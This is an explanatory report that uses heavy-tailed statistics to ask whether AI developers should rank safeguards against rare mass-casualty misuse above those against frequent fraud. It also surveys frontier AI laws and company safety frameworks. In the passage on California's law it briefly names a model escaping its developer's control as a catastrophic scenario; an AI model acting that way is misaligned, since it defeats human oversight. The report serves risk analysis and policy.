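# How the tail of the harm distribution decides which AI misuse safeguards rank first

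## Two kinds of safeguard and the question of which comes first

The ways people misuse AI systems differ enormously in how often they happen and how much harm they do. A scammer may use a chatbot to write a thousand convincing letters in a morning. A group that wants to start an epidemic may ask the same chatbot for laboratory advice, though possibly no such group will ever succeed. Developers and governments have safeguards against both. A safeguard is any measure that makes misuse of an AI system less likely, less successful or less harmful, such as a filter that blocks certain answers, an identity check on customers, or a team that finds and closes criminal accounts.

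Suppose a developer has money for one more safeguard. It can fund a filter that stops its model from helping with biological weapons, or better detection of customers who use the model for fraud and routine cybercrime. The filter would prevent nothing in most years, but in one year it might prevent an epidemic. The detection system would prevent some harm every week, none of it large enough to make the news. The developer wants to know which would prevent more harm per dollar.

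Safeguards against mass-casualty attacks, or worst-case safeguards, are already a substantial expense. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the AI company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, lists the safeguards the company maintains against chemical and biological weapons: automated classifiers that guard the model, exemptions for trusted users, paid hunts for weaknesses, and security controls against theft of the model. Safeguards against frequent harms look for patterns across many accounts, such as bulk phishing or fake shopfronts. Subject matter alone doesn't distinguish the two kinds, because cyber misuse ranges from a stolen password to an attack on a power grid, and a safeguard that catches one may miss the other.

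### Expected harm

The usual measure for such a choice is expected harm, which is the number of attacks per year multiplied by their mean severity. Severity is the harm that one attack does, in deaths or in money. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) splits the same quantity into three factors: attempts per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the harm per success. (The two versions agree if a failed attempt counts as an attack of severity zero.) This split is useful because AI can affect each factor separately, by letting criminals try more often, succeed more often, or do more damage when they succeed. Researchers use "uplift" to mean the increase in an attacker's chance of success, reach or volume that comes from using AI.

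As an invented example, suppose criminals commit 100,000 AI-assisted frauds a year at $5,000 each, for a total of $500 million. Suppose also that a biological attack has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening in any given year and would do $1 trillion of damage, so its expected harm is $1 billion a year. If both safeguards cost the same and each removes a tenth of its own kind of harm, the filter prevents an expected $100 million a year and the fraud detection prevents $50 million. If the chance of a biological attack is instead 1 in 10,000, the filter prevents only $10 million and ranks second. Experience would not help the developer much to tell which probability was right, because under either one a century without any attack is the most likely outcome.

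### Severity and its tail

Attacks vary in severity, so a single probability and a single severity can't describe them. A severity distribution gives the probability of each level of severity, given that an attack happens. The developer's choice depends most on the distribution's tail, which covers the most severe attacks, and in particular on how fast the probability falls as severity grows.

Human heights have a thin tail. The tallest man on record stood 2.72 metres, less than twice the average, and adding him to a group of a thousand people would barely change the group's average height. City sizes have a heavy tail. If Tokyo, with its more than 30 million people, is added to a list of a thousand towns of 10,000 inhabitants each, it accounts for about three-quarters of the total population. If the harm from attacks is distributed like heights, the developer can estimate the total from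 ordinary cases, but if it is distributed like city sizes, a few extreme attacks can make up most of the total.

Statisticians call a distribution heavy-tailed when the probability of exceeding a large value falls more slowly than any exponential. In an exponential distribution with a mean of 100 deaths, every 69 additional deaths halve the probability, and the chance that an attack kills more than 10,000 people is about 4 in 10^44. That is never, for practical purposes. The best-known heavy-tailed alternative is the Pareto distribution, or power law, in which every *doubling* of severity cuts the probability by the same factor:

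P(severity > x) = (m / x)^a, for x of at least m

Here m is the smallest severity the distribution covers, and the exponent a is the tail index. A smaller a means a heavier tail. The probability of the worst cases can differ by almost any factor between two distributions with the same mean. With m at 50 deaths and a at 2, the mean is again 100 deaths, but the chance of exceeding 10,000 is now 1 in 40,000.

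Many papers report the steepness of a power law as the density exponent rather than the tail index, and the two are easy to confuse. The density exponent describes the density, the curve whose area between two severities is the probability of landing between them. The density is the rate at which P falls as x grows. Differentiating x^−a gives a multiple of x^−(a+1), so the density exponent equals the tail index plus one. At a tail index of 1 or below, the mean is infinite unless the distribution has a cap, a largest possible severity. Someone who reads a density exponent of 1.8 as a tail index will conclude that the mean is finite, when the tail index is really 0.8 and the uncapped mean is infinite.

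The table gives both exponents and the chance that an attack that has reached a given severity turns out to be at least 10 or 10,000 times worse.

| Tail index | Density exponent | At least 10 times worse | At least 10,000 times worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 in 3 | 1 in 100 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1.5 | 2.5 | 1 in 32 | 1 in 1 million |
| 2 | 3 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 million |

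An attack that kills a million people is 10,000 times as deadly as one that kills a hundred. Raising the tail index from 1 to 2 makes an attack that kills at least a hundred people 10,000 times less likely to kill at least a million. The tail index, m and the cap together determine the tail share, which is the fraction of expected harm that comes from attacks above a given severity.

### Current rules already favour the tail

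Lawmakers and the largest developers have acted before anyone has measured the tail. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 (SB 53) gives companies that train the most capable models duties that centre on "catastrophic risk". Under the definition reproduced in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025), the risk must be foreseeable and material, and the model must contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to property losses above $1 billion. An analysis by a California State Assembly committee adds that the harm must arise from a single incident. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a law firm's summary, lists the scenarios that qualify: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, cyberattacks or serious crimes without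 meaningful human oversight, and a model's escape from its developer's control.

New York's counterpart is the RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a law firm's client alert. Its original bar was 100 or more people dead or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion in damage, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, has the same bar as California's law, more than 50 people dead or seriously injured or more than $1 billion in damage from a single incident. California also lowered its casualty figure, which was more than 100 people in an earlier draft of SB 53, according to an Assembly committee's analysis.

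As an example of the developer's fraud problem, suppose a gang uses a model to cheat 100,000 people out of $20,000 each. The total is $2 billion, twice the monetary bar, but the scheme appears to fall outside New York's definition for two reasons. If each fraud is its own incident, none comes close to $1 billion. Theft also counts only where the model acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", and here the gang is supervising it. The same condition applies to cyberattacks, so on a plain reading even a $5 billion attack would not qualify if human hackers directed the model throughout. The condition does not apply to weapons, so expert-level help to a person building a biological weapon counts however closely that person directs the work.

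Anterola and colleagues wanted to compare the yearly harm from AI-assisted cybercrime with the $1 billion figure, but had to warn readers that the first is an annual total and the second is a threshold for a single incident. World cybercrime losses, which they take to be roughly $500 billion a year, could double without any single incident reaching that threshold.

The companies' own thresholds are mostly higher. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI adds that its safeguards also address many harms below this level. In May 2026 it published a second document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its legal obligations. This one sets a lower threshold of more than 50 fatalities or $1 billion in damage from a single incident.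 It also says that OpenAI puts biological evaluations ahead of others in the weapons category because biological threats could be more severe. The older framework still applies to the gravest risks, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* records that the company applied it to its new model Astra in September 2026. But OpenAI had said in August that it was rewriting the older framework, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, so the threshold of thousands of deaths or grave injuries may change.

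OpenAI's cyber tiers are a partial exception to the emphasis on rare disasters. A model reaches the middle tier of the governance framework if, among other things, it can automate existing cyberattacks and increase their volume. This criterion concerns how often attacks happen, and a safeguard that addresses it would also stop a good deal of ordinary crime.

Anthropic gives no number for catastrophic risk. Version 3.4 of its policy, in force since 8 July 2026, uses the phrase in its plain meaning, for harms such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems", and leaves statutory definitions to separate documents. One of its thresholds uses COVID-19, which killed millions, as a comparison. It covers models that could replace the scarce experts a well-funded team would need to develop novel chemical or biological weapons whose consequences could match or exceed those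 of the pandemic. Anthropic leaves other concerns to its Usage Policy and its research on societal impacts. Cyber misuse has no threshold of its own. Anterola and colleagues found that Anthropic deferred a decision on one in version 2.2 and dropped the category in version 3.0.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, sets Critical Capability Levels at the point where a model without extra safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. For misuse, these levels cover weapons, cyberattacks and large-scale manipulation. In April 2026 Google DeepMind added Tracked Capability Levels for less severe risks, which it calls "significant" and which can appear in less capable models. So far it has added these lower levels for weapons, automated AI research and misaligned models, but not for cyber misuse.

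These thresholds of fifty casualties, thousands of casualties and a pandemic differ by a factor of a hundred or more at each step. They also imply different exchange rates between lives and money, which the developer needs to compare an epidemic with a fraud. A threshold of 50 people or $1 billion implies $20 million per person killed or seriously hurt, while one of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars implies nearer $100 million. Nobody seems to have meant either ratio as a valuation, but a ranking that depends on the exchange rate will reflect the rate the developer picks.

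### What the ranking depends on

OpenAI says it sets a high bar so that the most severe risks receive "attention commensurate with their magnitude". Google DeepMind (2025) similarly described its framework as a way to address risks "in proportion to their severity". Both reasons concern the size of an attack but not its frequency. A developer who followed them literally would buy the biological filter even in the second of the invented cases above, where it prevents a fifth as much harm as the fraud detection. In practice, both companies do account for frequency later. OpenAI considers the "scale and probability of harm" when it judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and Google DeepMind looks at how often related events have happened. A high bar can also be justified on grounds other than expected harm. For instance, criminal law already covers theft and fraud, and banks have their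 own reasons to detect them. But if the aim is to prevent the most harm for the money, which safeguard comes first depends on the tail of the harm distribution.

Given the costs and effects of two safeguards and the number of attacks, one can solve for the break-even tail index, the value of a at which both prevent equal expected harm for the same cost. The filter, which guards against the worst cases, should come first if the real tail is heavier than that, and fraud detection should come first if it is lighter.

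The work of Anterola and colleagues suggests that it is hard to tell which side of the break-even point the real tail is on. They put numbers on cyber harm, but they describe the inputs as illustrative and largely their own judgement. Their central calculations also hold the harm per successful attack fixed, so AI can increase the number of attacks but not their size. When they applied the same method to biological attacks, they found the public evidence too thin to support a numerical threshold.

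## How the tail index decides the ranking

The developer doesn't know the tail index of AI-enabled attacks, but can work out in advance what each possible value would imply. Most of these calculations use one formula, which gives the tail share. The death counts, caps and percentages below are round numbers chosen for illustration, not estimates of any real threat.

### The share of harm above a threshold

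Take a Pareto distribution that runs from a minimum severity m up to a cap H, and pick a threshold T between them. The density at severity x is proportional to x^−(a+1). An attack of severity x does x units of harm, so attacks near that severity contribute harm in proportion to x times the density, which is x^−a. Integrating from T to H gives the harm above the threshold, up to a constant:

(H^(1−a) − T^(1−a)) / (1 − a)

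Integrating from m to H gives the total harm, up to the same constant. In the ratio of the two, the constant and the factor 1 − a cancel:

Tail share = (H^(1−a) − T^(1−a)) / (H^(1−a) − m^(1−a))

At a = 1 this gives zero divided by zero, so that case needs its own integral. The quantity to integrate is then 1/x, whose integral is a logarithm:

Tail share at a = 1: ln(H/T) / ln(H/m)

With no cap and a above 1, the terms in H vanish and the share is (T/m)^(1−a). *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* derives this formula using the density exponent, which equals a + 1.

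The tail share has a close parallel in insurance. *Loss Data Analytics* (2018), an actuarial textbook, describes a "franchise deductible", under which the insurer pays nothing for a loss up to the deductible and the whole loss if it is larger. The insurer's expected payment divided by the expected loss is the tail share, with T equal to the deductible.

Suppose the least severe attack kills 1 person, harm is capped at 100 million deaths, and the developer wants to know how much of the expected harm comes from attacks that kill more than 1,000 people.

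| Tail index | Chance that an attack kills more than 1,000 | Share of expected deaths from such attacks | Mean deaths per attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 in 32 | 99.7% | 10,000 |
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 62.5% | 18 |
| 1.4 | 1 in 16,000 | 6% | 3.5 |
| 2 | 1 in 1 million | 0.1% | 2 |

At a tail index of 1, the deadliest one in a thousand attacks account for five-eighths (62.5%) of all deaths. The range from 1 to 100 million deaths contains eight tenfold steps (1 to 10, 10 to 100, and so on). Each step carries the same expected harm, because an attack ten times as deadly is ten times as rare. Five of the eight steps are above 1,000 deaths, a level that one attack in a thousand exceeds.

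At any other tail index a, each step contributes 10^(1−a) times as much harm as the step below it. At a = 0.5 that multiplier is about 3.2, so attacks that kill more than 10 million people account for 68% of expected deaths. At a = 1.4 it is 0.4, so attacks that kill fewer than 10 people account for 60% of expected deaths.

*Catastrophe, Social Collapse, and Human Extinction* (Hanson, 2007) used the same reasoning to set priorities among disasters. Hanson, an economist, calls the tail index of a type of disaster its "power". He points out that when the power is one, small and large disasters both matter, because each doubling of size carries equal harm. When it is below one, he argues, anyone willing to spend money on small events should spend far more on the very largest. He applied the rule to published estimates, such as 0.41 for war deaths and 1.4 for terrorist attacks, and called the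 result "a very crude and initial analysis".

The developer can use his rule to find where the harm is, but also needs to know how much of it each dollar would prevent. If no safeguard does much against the worst attacks, the money may do more good elsewhere, even when those attacks account for most of the deaths.

### The break-even tail index

Suppose that a filter stops only attacks that would kill more than 1,000 people, and a detection system stops only attacks that would kill fewer. They cost the same, and for the moment one severity distribution covers all the attacks they face. Let f be the fraction of harm above the threshold that the filter prevents, d the fraction of harm below it that the detection system prevents, and S the tail share. With N attacks a year of mean severity M:

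Filter: N × M × S × f deaths prevented a year

Detection system: N × M × (1 − S) × d deaths prevented a year

The filter prevents more when S × f is greater than (1 − S) × d, which rearranges to:

S > d / (d + f)

N and M cancel, so the developer can rank these two safeguards without knowing how often attacks happen or how many people the average attack kills. If the two safeguards cost different amounts, f and d should be fractions prevented per dollar.

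When both safeguards are equally effective within their own ranges, the filter should come first if more than half of the expected harm lies above 1,000 deaths. That share falls steadily as the tail index a rises, and it equals half only when a is about 1.06, a value that must be found numerically. At that value, each tenfold range of deaths carries about 12% less expected harm than the one below, and the bottom three ranges together carry as much as the top five.

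If the detection system is four times as effective, the filter needs a tail share above 80% to rank first, and the break-even tail index drops to about 0.91. The same calculation applies to other ratios.

| Effectiveness of detection relative to the filter | Tail share the filter needs | Break-even tail index |
|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 20% | 1.22 |
| Equal | 50% | 1.06 |
| 4 times | 80% | 0.91 |
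| 10 times | 91% | 0.82 |
| 100 times | 99% | 0.60 |

The relative effectiveness in this table varies by a factor of 400, while the break-even tail index only falls from 1.22 to 0.60. If the real tail index is far from 1, the developer can therefore rank the safeguards with only a rough idea of how well they work. At a = 0.5, the detection system would have to be about 325 times as effective as the filter to match it, which is possible only if the filter stops less than a third of one percent of the harm in its range. At a = 1.4, the filter would have to be 15 times as effective as the detection system to match it. But if the tail index is close to 1, the ranking depends on ordinary differences in quality and price.

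The detection system can rank first even when the harm distribution seems top-heavy. *Foundations of Descriptive and Inferential Statistics* (2013), a set of lecture notes, gives a tail index of about 1.16 for the 80/20 rule, under which 20% of people own 80% of the wealth. At that index, only 29% of expected deaths in this example come from events that kill more than 1,000 people.

The break-even value also depends on the threshold, T. It is exactly 1 when T is the geometric midpoint of the range, with as many tenfold steps below it as above, which in the example is 10,000 deaths. Lowering T widens the range of harms the filter covers and raises the break-even value. At 50 deaths, close to the casualty figure in the California and New York laws, the break-even value is about 1.17.

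The same laws also set a threshold of $1 billion. If losses ranged from $1,000 to $1 trillion, six tenfold steps would lie below that threshold and three above it, and the break-even value would be about 0.93. With the same tail index of 1.05, the filter would rank first if the developer counts deaths and second if it counts money. The tail index may also change with the unit. Hanson's list, for example, gives hurricanes a power of 0.98 by dollar losses and 0.58 by deaths.

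All these conversions into a tail index assume that one power law holds from the smallest attack to the largest. *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* warns that few real distributions follow a power law over their entire range, and gives wildfire sizes as an example in which the far tail may fall off faster. The condition on S, however, holds for a distribution of any shape, so a developer who could estimate the tail share directly would not need the tail index.

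In the cyber model of Anterola and colleagues, an assumption about how harm is divided among attackers can decide which safeguard ranks first. They estimate, for illustration, that AI would add $67.9 billion a year in cybercrime harm if the public could use a highly capable model through an ordinary API, the interface through which customers' software calls the model. Phishing, business email fraud and commodity malware account for $49.65 billion of this, and more skilled attackers account for $18.25 billion. By the condition above, a safeguard that worked only against the skilled attackers would have to be 2.7 times as effective per dollar to match one that worked only against the rest. But they call the dominance of low-skill attacks "a modelling choice rather than an independent finding". They also sort attacks by the attacker's skill, which is only a rough guide to severity.

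### What the cap changes

A cap on deaths can't exceed the world's population, and may be much lower if attackers face other limits. To see its effect, the developer needs the mean of a capped Pareto distribution, which Zaninetti and Ferraro (2008), in *On the Truncated Pareto Distribution with applications*, give in the course of a study of stars and asteroids:

Mean = (a × m / (a − 1)) × (1 − (m/H)^(a−1)) / (1 − (m/H)^a), for a other than 1

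At a = 0.5, the mean simplifies to the square root of m × H. With m at 1 death and H at 100 million, the mean is 10,000 deaths. If the developer raises the cap H to 8 billion, roughly the world's population, the mean rises to about 89,000. The same change raises the mean from about 18 to 23 at a = 1, and at a = 1.4 the mean stays near 3.5.

The higher cap hardly changes the comparison between the filter and the detection system in the example. The mean cancels out, and the break-even tail index moves only from 1.06 to 1.08.

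The cap can change the ranking when the two safeguards face different kinds of attack, as in the developer's original choice between epidemics and fraud. Each kind has its own number of attacks and its own mean harm, so these don't cancel out of the comparison. Suppose that a biological attack happens once a century on average and that a filter would prevent a tenth of the deaths. Suppose also that the alternative safeguard reliably saves 50 lives a year from some frequent harm, which avoids having to compare lives with money. At a tail index of 0.5 and a cap of 100 million deaths, the filter saves an expected 10 lives a year and ranks second. Raising the cap to 8 billion increases that to 89 and ranks the filter first, even though the developer has learned nothing new about attacks. At a tail index of 1.4, the filter saves about one life every three centuries under either cap.

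How the distribution ends can also affect the mean. The formula above treats attacks beyond the cap as impossible. Hanson considers two alternatives. In the first, an event strong enough to kill more people than exist kills everyone, so all the probability beyond the cap is placed at the cap. In the second, some people resist better than others, and deaths level off gradually as they approach the whole population. For a tail index of 0.5 and a population of 8 billion, the mean is about 179,000 deaths under the first alternative and 140,000 under the second, compared with 89,000 under the formula. For a tail index of 1.4, all three give a mean of 3.5 deaths.

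The developer may not be able to determine from data which cap to use. Beirlant, Fraga Alves and colleagues (2014), in *Extreme value statistics for truncated Pareto-type distributions*, developed estimators for both capped and uncapped tails because analysts do not always know which kind they have. *Understanding heavy tails in a bounded world* (2010) distinguishes soft truncation from hard truncation, under which the tail index is harder to estimate, and states that the truncation regime "is never known".

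A wrong guess about the cap can also distort the estimate of the tail index. Zaninetti and Ferraro fitted both kinds of distribution to the masses of 52 nearby stars. They got a tail index of 1.45 with a cap at the heaviest star in the sample, and 1.77 with no cap. That difference is twice the gap between the break-even values for equal and fourfold effectiveness in the developer's example.

### Three ways a safeguard can act

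So far each safeguard has worked on one side of a threshold. More generally, a safeguard prevents a fraction r(x) of the harm from attacks of severity x. To find the total benefit, the developer multiplies r(x) by the expected harm at each severity and adds up the results. Three patterns are especially useful.

Some safeguards reduce attacks of every severity by the same percentage. If a developer closes a tenth of criminal accounts, and their owners would have carried out the same mix of small and large attacks as everyone else, then r(x) is 10% at every x. Expected harm falls by 10% at any tail index and under any cap. The number of lives saved still depends on the tail, because the total expected without the safeguard does. But a safeguard that reduces attacks of every severity by 10% always ranks above one that reduces them by 5% at the same price.

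If one safeguard's r(x) is a fixed multiple of another's, the multiple factors out of the sum, so their ranking is the same for every severity distribution. A change in the tail can therefore reverse the ranking only if the safeguards' relative effectiveness differs between mild and severe attacks. If the filter's advantage over the detection system grows steadily with severity, a heavier tail always favors the filter, and the two break even at no more than one tail index.

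Anterola and colleagues' basic model treats restricted access to an AI system as pure thinning. It multiplies the harm from public API access by one number, the "exposure scalar", to get the harm under stricter conditions. On their central figures, exposure would have to fall to about 1.5% of its level under public access to bring the added harm below $1 billion a year. They say their numbers for each release condition are unsourced, and recommend audits of how often people evade identity checks and monitoring.

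Such audits would also help estimate the shape of r(x). Suppose an identity check stops 20% of the harm from attacks that would kill fewer than 1,000 people, but only 2% of the harm from larger attacks because those attackers are more skilled. The check would then prevent 19% of expected deaths at a tail index of 1.4 but only 2% at 0.5. A developer who tested it on ordinary fraudsters and assumed it reduced harm by the same percentage for attacks of every size would greatly overestimate its benefit at a tail index of 0.5.

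Other safeguards stop only severe attacks. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes such measures, which make it difficult or unappealing to access the capabilities needed to cause severe harm. If a safeguard stops a fraction f of attacks above the threshold, regardless of their size, it reduces expected harm by f times the tail share. This reduction can be large or negligible, depending on the tail index a.

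A safeguard can also limit how bad an attack becomes after it has begun. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) separates protections on a model's API, which aim to make misuse less likely, from societal measures, which can lower the chance that an attack succeeds or the expected harm if it does. Hardened infrastructure might do both, by keeping some attackers out and stopping a failure at one power station from spreading to the next.

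*Loss Data Analytics* also has a counterpart for this, the policy limit, under which an insurer pays each loss only up to a fixed amount. Suppose a safeguard caps every attack at 1,000 deaths. Attacks that would have killed more still happen, but each kills exactly 1,000. The table compares this limit with the other two patterns.

| Tail index | Thin out all attacks by 10% | Stop half of attacks above 1,000 deaths | Hold every attack to 1,000 deaths |
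|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10% | 49.8% | 99.4% |
| 1 | 10% | 31% | 57% |
| 1.4 | 10% | 3% | 4% |
| 2 | 10% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

The safeguards are ranked by how much they reduce expected deaths. Preventing a tenth of all attacks ranks last when the tail index is 1 or below and first when it is 1.4 or above. At an index of about 1.22, it reduces expected deaths as much as stopping half of the severe attacks does, and at about 1.29, as much as the limit does.

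When the tail is heavy, limiting each attack to 1,000 deaths is almost as good as stopping every attack that would kill more than 1,000 people. At a tail index of 2, it is only half as good. *Pareto models for risk management* (2019) gives the mean severity above a threshold as a/(a − 1) times the threshold, for an uncapped Pareto distribution with tail index a above 1. At a = 2, attacks above 1,000 deaths would kill 2,000 people on average, and the limit saves half of them. At a = 1.1, they would kill 11,000 on average, and the limit saves 10 of every 11.

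Unlike a limit, a safeguard that reduces the harm from every attack by the same proportion has the same proportional effect at any tail index. If better emergency care halved the deaths from every attack, expected deaths would halve, just as if half of the attacks had never happened.

Few real safeguards will fit one pattern exactly. Hanson notes that large wars and plagues often begin as small events that go wrong, so preventing small events may be the best way to prevent large ones. The developer can allow for this by assuming that the detection system also has some effect above the threshold. If it stops half as large a fraction of harm there as it does below, the break-even tail index for equally effective safeguards falls from 1.06 to about 0.98. Hanson also gives an opposite example, in which letting more countries have nuclear weapons can discourage small wars but encourage large ones.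 If a safeguard has a similar side effect, r(x) is negative at the top of the range, and a heavy enough tail could make the safeguard do more harm than good.

If AI uplift lets attackers try twice as often at every severity, expected harm doubles, but the tail share and the ranking of the filter and the detection system stay the same. If AI mainly helps attackers do more damage, the tail grows heavier. In the example, a fall in the tail index from 1.4 to 1 would raise the share of deaths from attacks that kill more than 1,000 people from 6% to 62.5%, and the filter would overtake an equally effective detection system. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a study of insurance for AI agents, warns that losses from agents could also become heavy-tailed if people make little effort to control the extreme risks. Rare, severe events would then dominate the expected loss.

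## Why expected values become unreliable when the tail is unknown

The calculations so far assumed that the developer knows the tail index. In practice the developer has to estimate it, and estimates of expected harm can then be unreliable for three reasons. The mean may be infinite, or finite only because of a cap that nobody can measure. Even when the mean is finite, the developer may learn very little about it from past attacks. And a developer who is unsure of the tail index has to average over several possible values, which makes the tail heavier than it would be at the most likely value. A cap makes the mean finite, but it helps much less with a short record of attacks or an uncertain tail index.

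### When the mean is infinite

An ordinary-looking gamble can have an infinite mean. In the St. Petersburg paradox, a player tosses a coin until it lands tails, and wins $2 if that takes one toss, $4 if it takes two, $8 if it takes three, and so on. Each possible ending adds $1 to the expected winnings (half of $2, a quarter of $4, an eighth of $8), and there are infinitely many endings. Yet *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (Chen and Wang, 2024) points out that few people would pay more than $20 to play. The game has a tail index of 1, because doubling the prize halves the chance of winning it. If the bank can pay out no more than about $1 billion, the expected winnings drop from infinity to $31.

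Attacks with a tail index of 1 or below and no cap have an infinite mean for the same reason, and several familiar methods then stop working, including averaging past cases. When the mean is finite, the sample average approaches it as the sample grows. When the mean is infinite, Chen and Wang note, the sample average grows without limit. At a tail index of 0.5, with a minimum of 1 death, a typical record of 10 attacks averages roughly 35 deaths per attack, and a typical record of 100 attacks averages roughly 350. Both records come from the same distribution, but the longer one has a worse worst case, which dominates the average.

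Ranking by expected harm also fails. Suppose one filter stops 1% of attacks that would kill more than 1,000 people and another stops 50%. If the harm distribution has an infinite mean, each filter prevents an infinite number of expected deaths and leaves an infinite number, so the developer can't rank them this way, although the second is plainly better. Chen and Wang propose an "overtaking criterion", adapted from the economics of long-run growth, which compares two distributions percentile by percentile and adds up the differences. The infinite parts can then partly cancel, and the second filter ranks higher. But the criterion also ranks any such filter above any detection system that works only on smaller attacks, even if the detection system is perfect and the filter stops one large attack in a million. A developer with a limited budget would want some idea of the cap on harm before accepting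 that ranking.

Insurers normally make losses more predictable by pooling them, but Chen, Embrechts and Wang (2024) show in *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* that pooling makes large losses more likely when the losses have infinite means. If two companies each face one loss of at least $1 million, with a tail index of 0.5, each has a 3.2% chance of losing more than $1 billion on its own. If they agree to split both losses equally, that chance rises to 4.5% for each of them, because a single loss above $2 billion is enough to cost both companies more than $1 billion. At a tail index of 2, the same agreement would halve the chance. Mutual insurance among AI developers could therefore work well for routine fraud but badly for catastrophes.

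### The finite world

No real harm can exceed the world's total population or wealth, so the true mean is finite. Infinite-mean models might therefore seem to be of only mathematical interest.

Chen and Wang accept the premise but reply that infinite-mean models often fit the data better. They list tail index estimates from many fields, including 0.6 to 0.7 for losses from nuclear accidents, about 0.85 for the cost of fighting wildfires in Alberta, and 0.6 to 1.5 for earthquake losses. Chen and Shneer (2025), in *Risk aggregation and stochastic dominance for a class of heavy-tailed distributions*, add that a finite sample average is no evidence of a finite mean, since every finite sample has a finite average. An analyst can always cut off the tail or replace its far end with a thinner one, but Chen and colleagues warn that the results vary greatly with the method.

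Chen and colleagues prove that pooling still raises the chance of a large loss when losses are capped, if the cap is high enough. In the example above, capping each loss at $100 billion leaves the chance of losing more than $1 billion unchanged, at 3.2% without pooling and 4.5% with it.

The mean is finite, as the objection says, but it is still hard to estimate. With a tail index of 0.5 and a cap of 100 million deaths, the true mean is 10,000 deaths per attack, yet a typical record of 100 attacks averages only about 350. It would take many thousands of attacks for the average to become a reasonable estimate, because most of the expected deaths come from attacks that kill more than 10 million people, and only one attack in 4,600 is that deadly.

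### The shadow mean

Taleb and Cirillo (2015), in *On the shadow moments of apparently infinite-mean phenomena*, proposed a way to compute the mean of a harm that looks unbounded in the data but has a known upper limit. They first stretch the scale of severity so that the limit moves off to infinity. If x is the number of deaths, m the minimum and H the cap, the stretched value is:

z = m − H × ln((H − x) / (H − m))

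With a cap of 100 million, an attack that kills 1 million people gets a stretched value, z, of about 1.005 million, which is only half a percent higher. An attack that kills 50 million gets 69 million, and one that kills 99 million gets 460 million. Because z has no upper limit, the analyst can fit an ordinary power law to it. The analyst then converts the fitted distribution back to deaths and takes its mean, which Taleb and Cirillo call the shadow mean. "Shadow" refers to the part of the mean that comes from events too rare to have appeared in the record. They suggested using the method for war casualties and banks' operational losses, and *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (2020) applied it to epidemics.

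If z follows a power law with a tail index of 0.5, the shadow mean in the running example is about 17,700 deaths. Cutting the power law off at 100 million deaths instead gives a mean of 10,000, and counting every larger attack as exactly 100 million gives 20,000. A reply to the epidemics paper, *Finite-size scaling versus dual random variables and shadow moments* (2020), objects that the stretching formula is ad hoc, because infinitely many other formulas would also work and each would give a different mean. The reply also finds that a truncated power law gives a smaller mean than the formula does, as in this example.

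The criticism is fair, since only attacks that killed tens of millions of people could show which formula was right. But the three answers differ by at most a factor of two. The choice of cap can matter much more, and the analyst has to supply it. The shadow mean is a sensible replacement for an infinite mean when the limit is known, as it is for deaths from a disease that could reach everyone, but it is less useful for an attack whose practical limit is disputed.

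### How little a record can reveal about the mean

*The nonexistence of certain statistical procedures in nonparametric problems* (Bahadur and Savage, 1956) proves that a finite sample can't pin down a mean without some assumption about the distribution beyond the mean's existence. Suppose a procedure turns a sample into an interval that contains the true mean at least 95% of the time, whatever the distribution. Then the interval must also contain any other given number, whether 3 or 3 trillion, at least 95% of the time, which makes it useless as an estimate of the mean.

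When the tail is unknown, a test that rejects a true claim about the mean at most 5% of the time also rejects a false claim at most 5% of the time. The analyst could do as well by ignoring the data and rejecting one claim in twenty at random.

The proof uses the fact that a very rare, very large value can be missing from a sample and still change the mean. Suppose attacks kill 3.5 people on average. If one attack in 10,000 instead killed 100 million people, the mean would jump to about 10,000, but 99% of records of 100 attacks would contain no such catastrophe and would look exactly like records from the original world. An interval that covers the mean 95% of the time in the changed world must therefore include 10,000 nearly 95% of the time in the original world too. Making the catastrophe a hundred times rarer and a hundred times larger brings that figure even closer to 95%, because the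 mean stays the same but 99.99% of records now miss the catastrophe. The same argument works for any other mean.

Expected values become unreliable when there is no limit on how bad an unseen case could be, even if the tail isn't heavy. According to Romano and Wolf (2000), in *Finite Sample Nonparametric Inference and Large Sample Efficiency*, the theorem holds even if the analyst knows that the distribution's mean, variance and all higher moments are finite. The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) also concludes that an interval for the mean can be both valid for every distribution and finite in length only if the values are bounded.

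In the example, the catastrophe a hundred times larger would have killed 10 billion people, more than are alive. A cap on harm blocks the argument at that point, and Romano and Wolf construct valid intervals for any quantity with a known range. They also show that standard methods can fail badly even when the range is known. The bootstrap, for example, estimates uncertainty by drawing new samples from the existing record, so if the record contains no catastrophe, none of the new samples will either.

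A valid interval can still be far too wide to be useful. Suppose that 100 recorded attacks killed one person each and that the cap is 100 million deaths. If each attack had just under a 3% chance of reaching the cap, there would still be a 5% chance that none of the 100 did. A 95% upper limit on the mean must therefore be at least about 2.9 million deaths per attack. To lower the limit to 10,000, the developer would need a record of about 30,000 attacks without a catastrophe.

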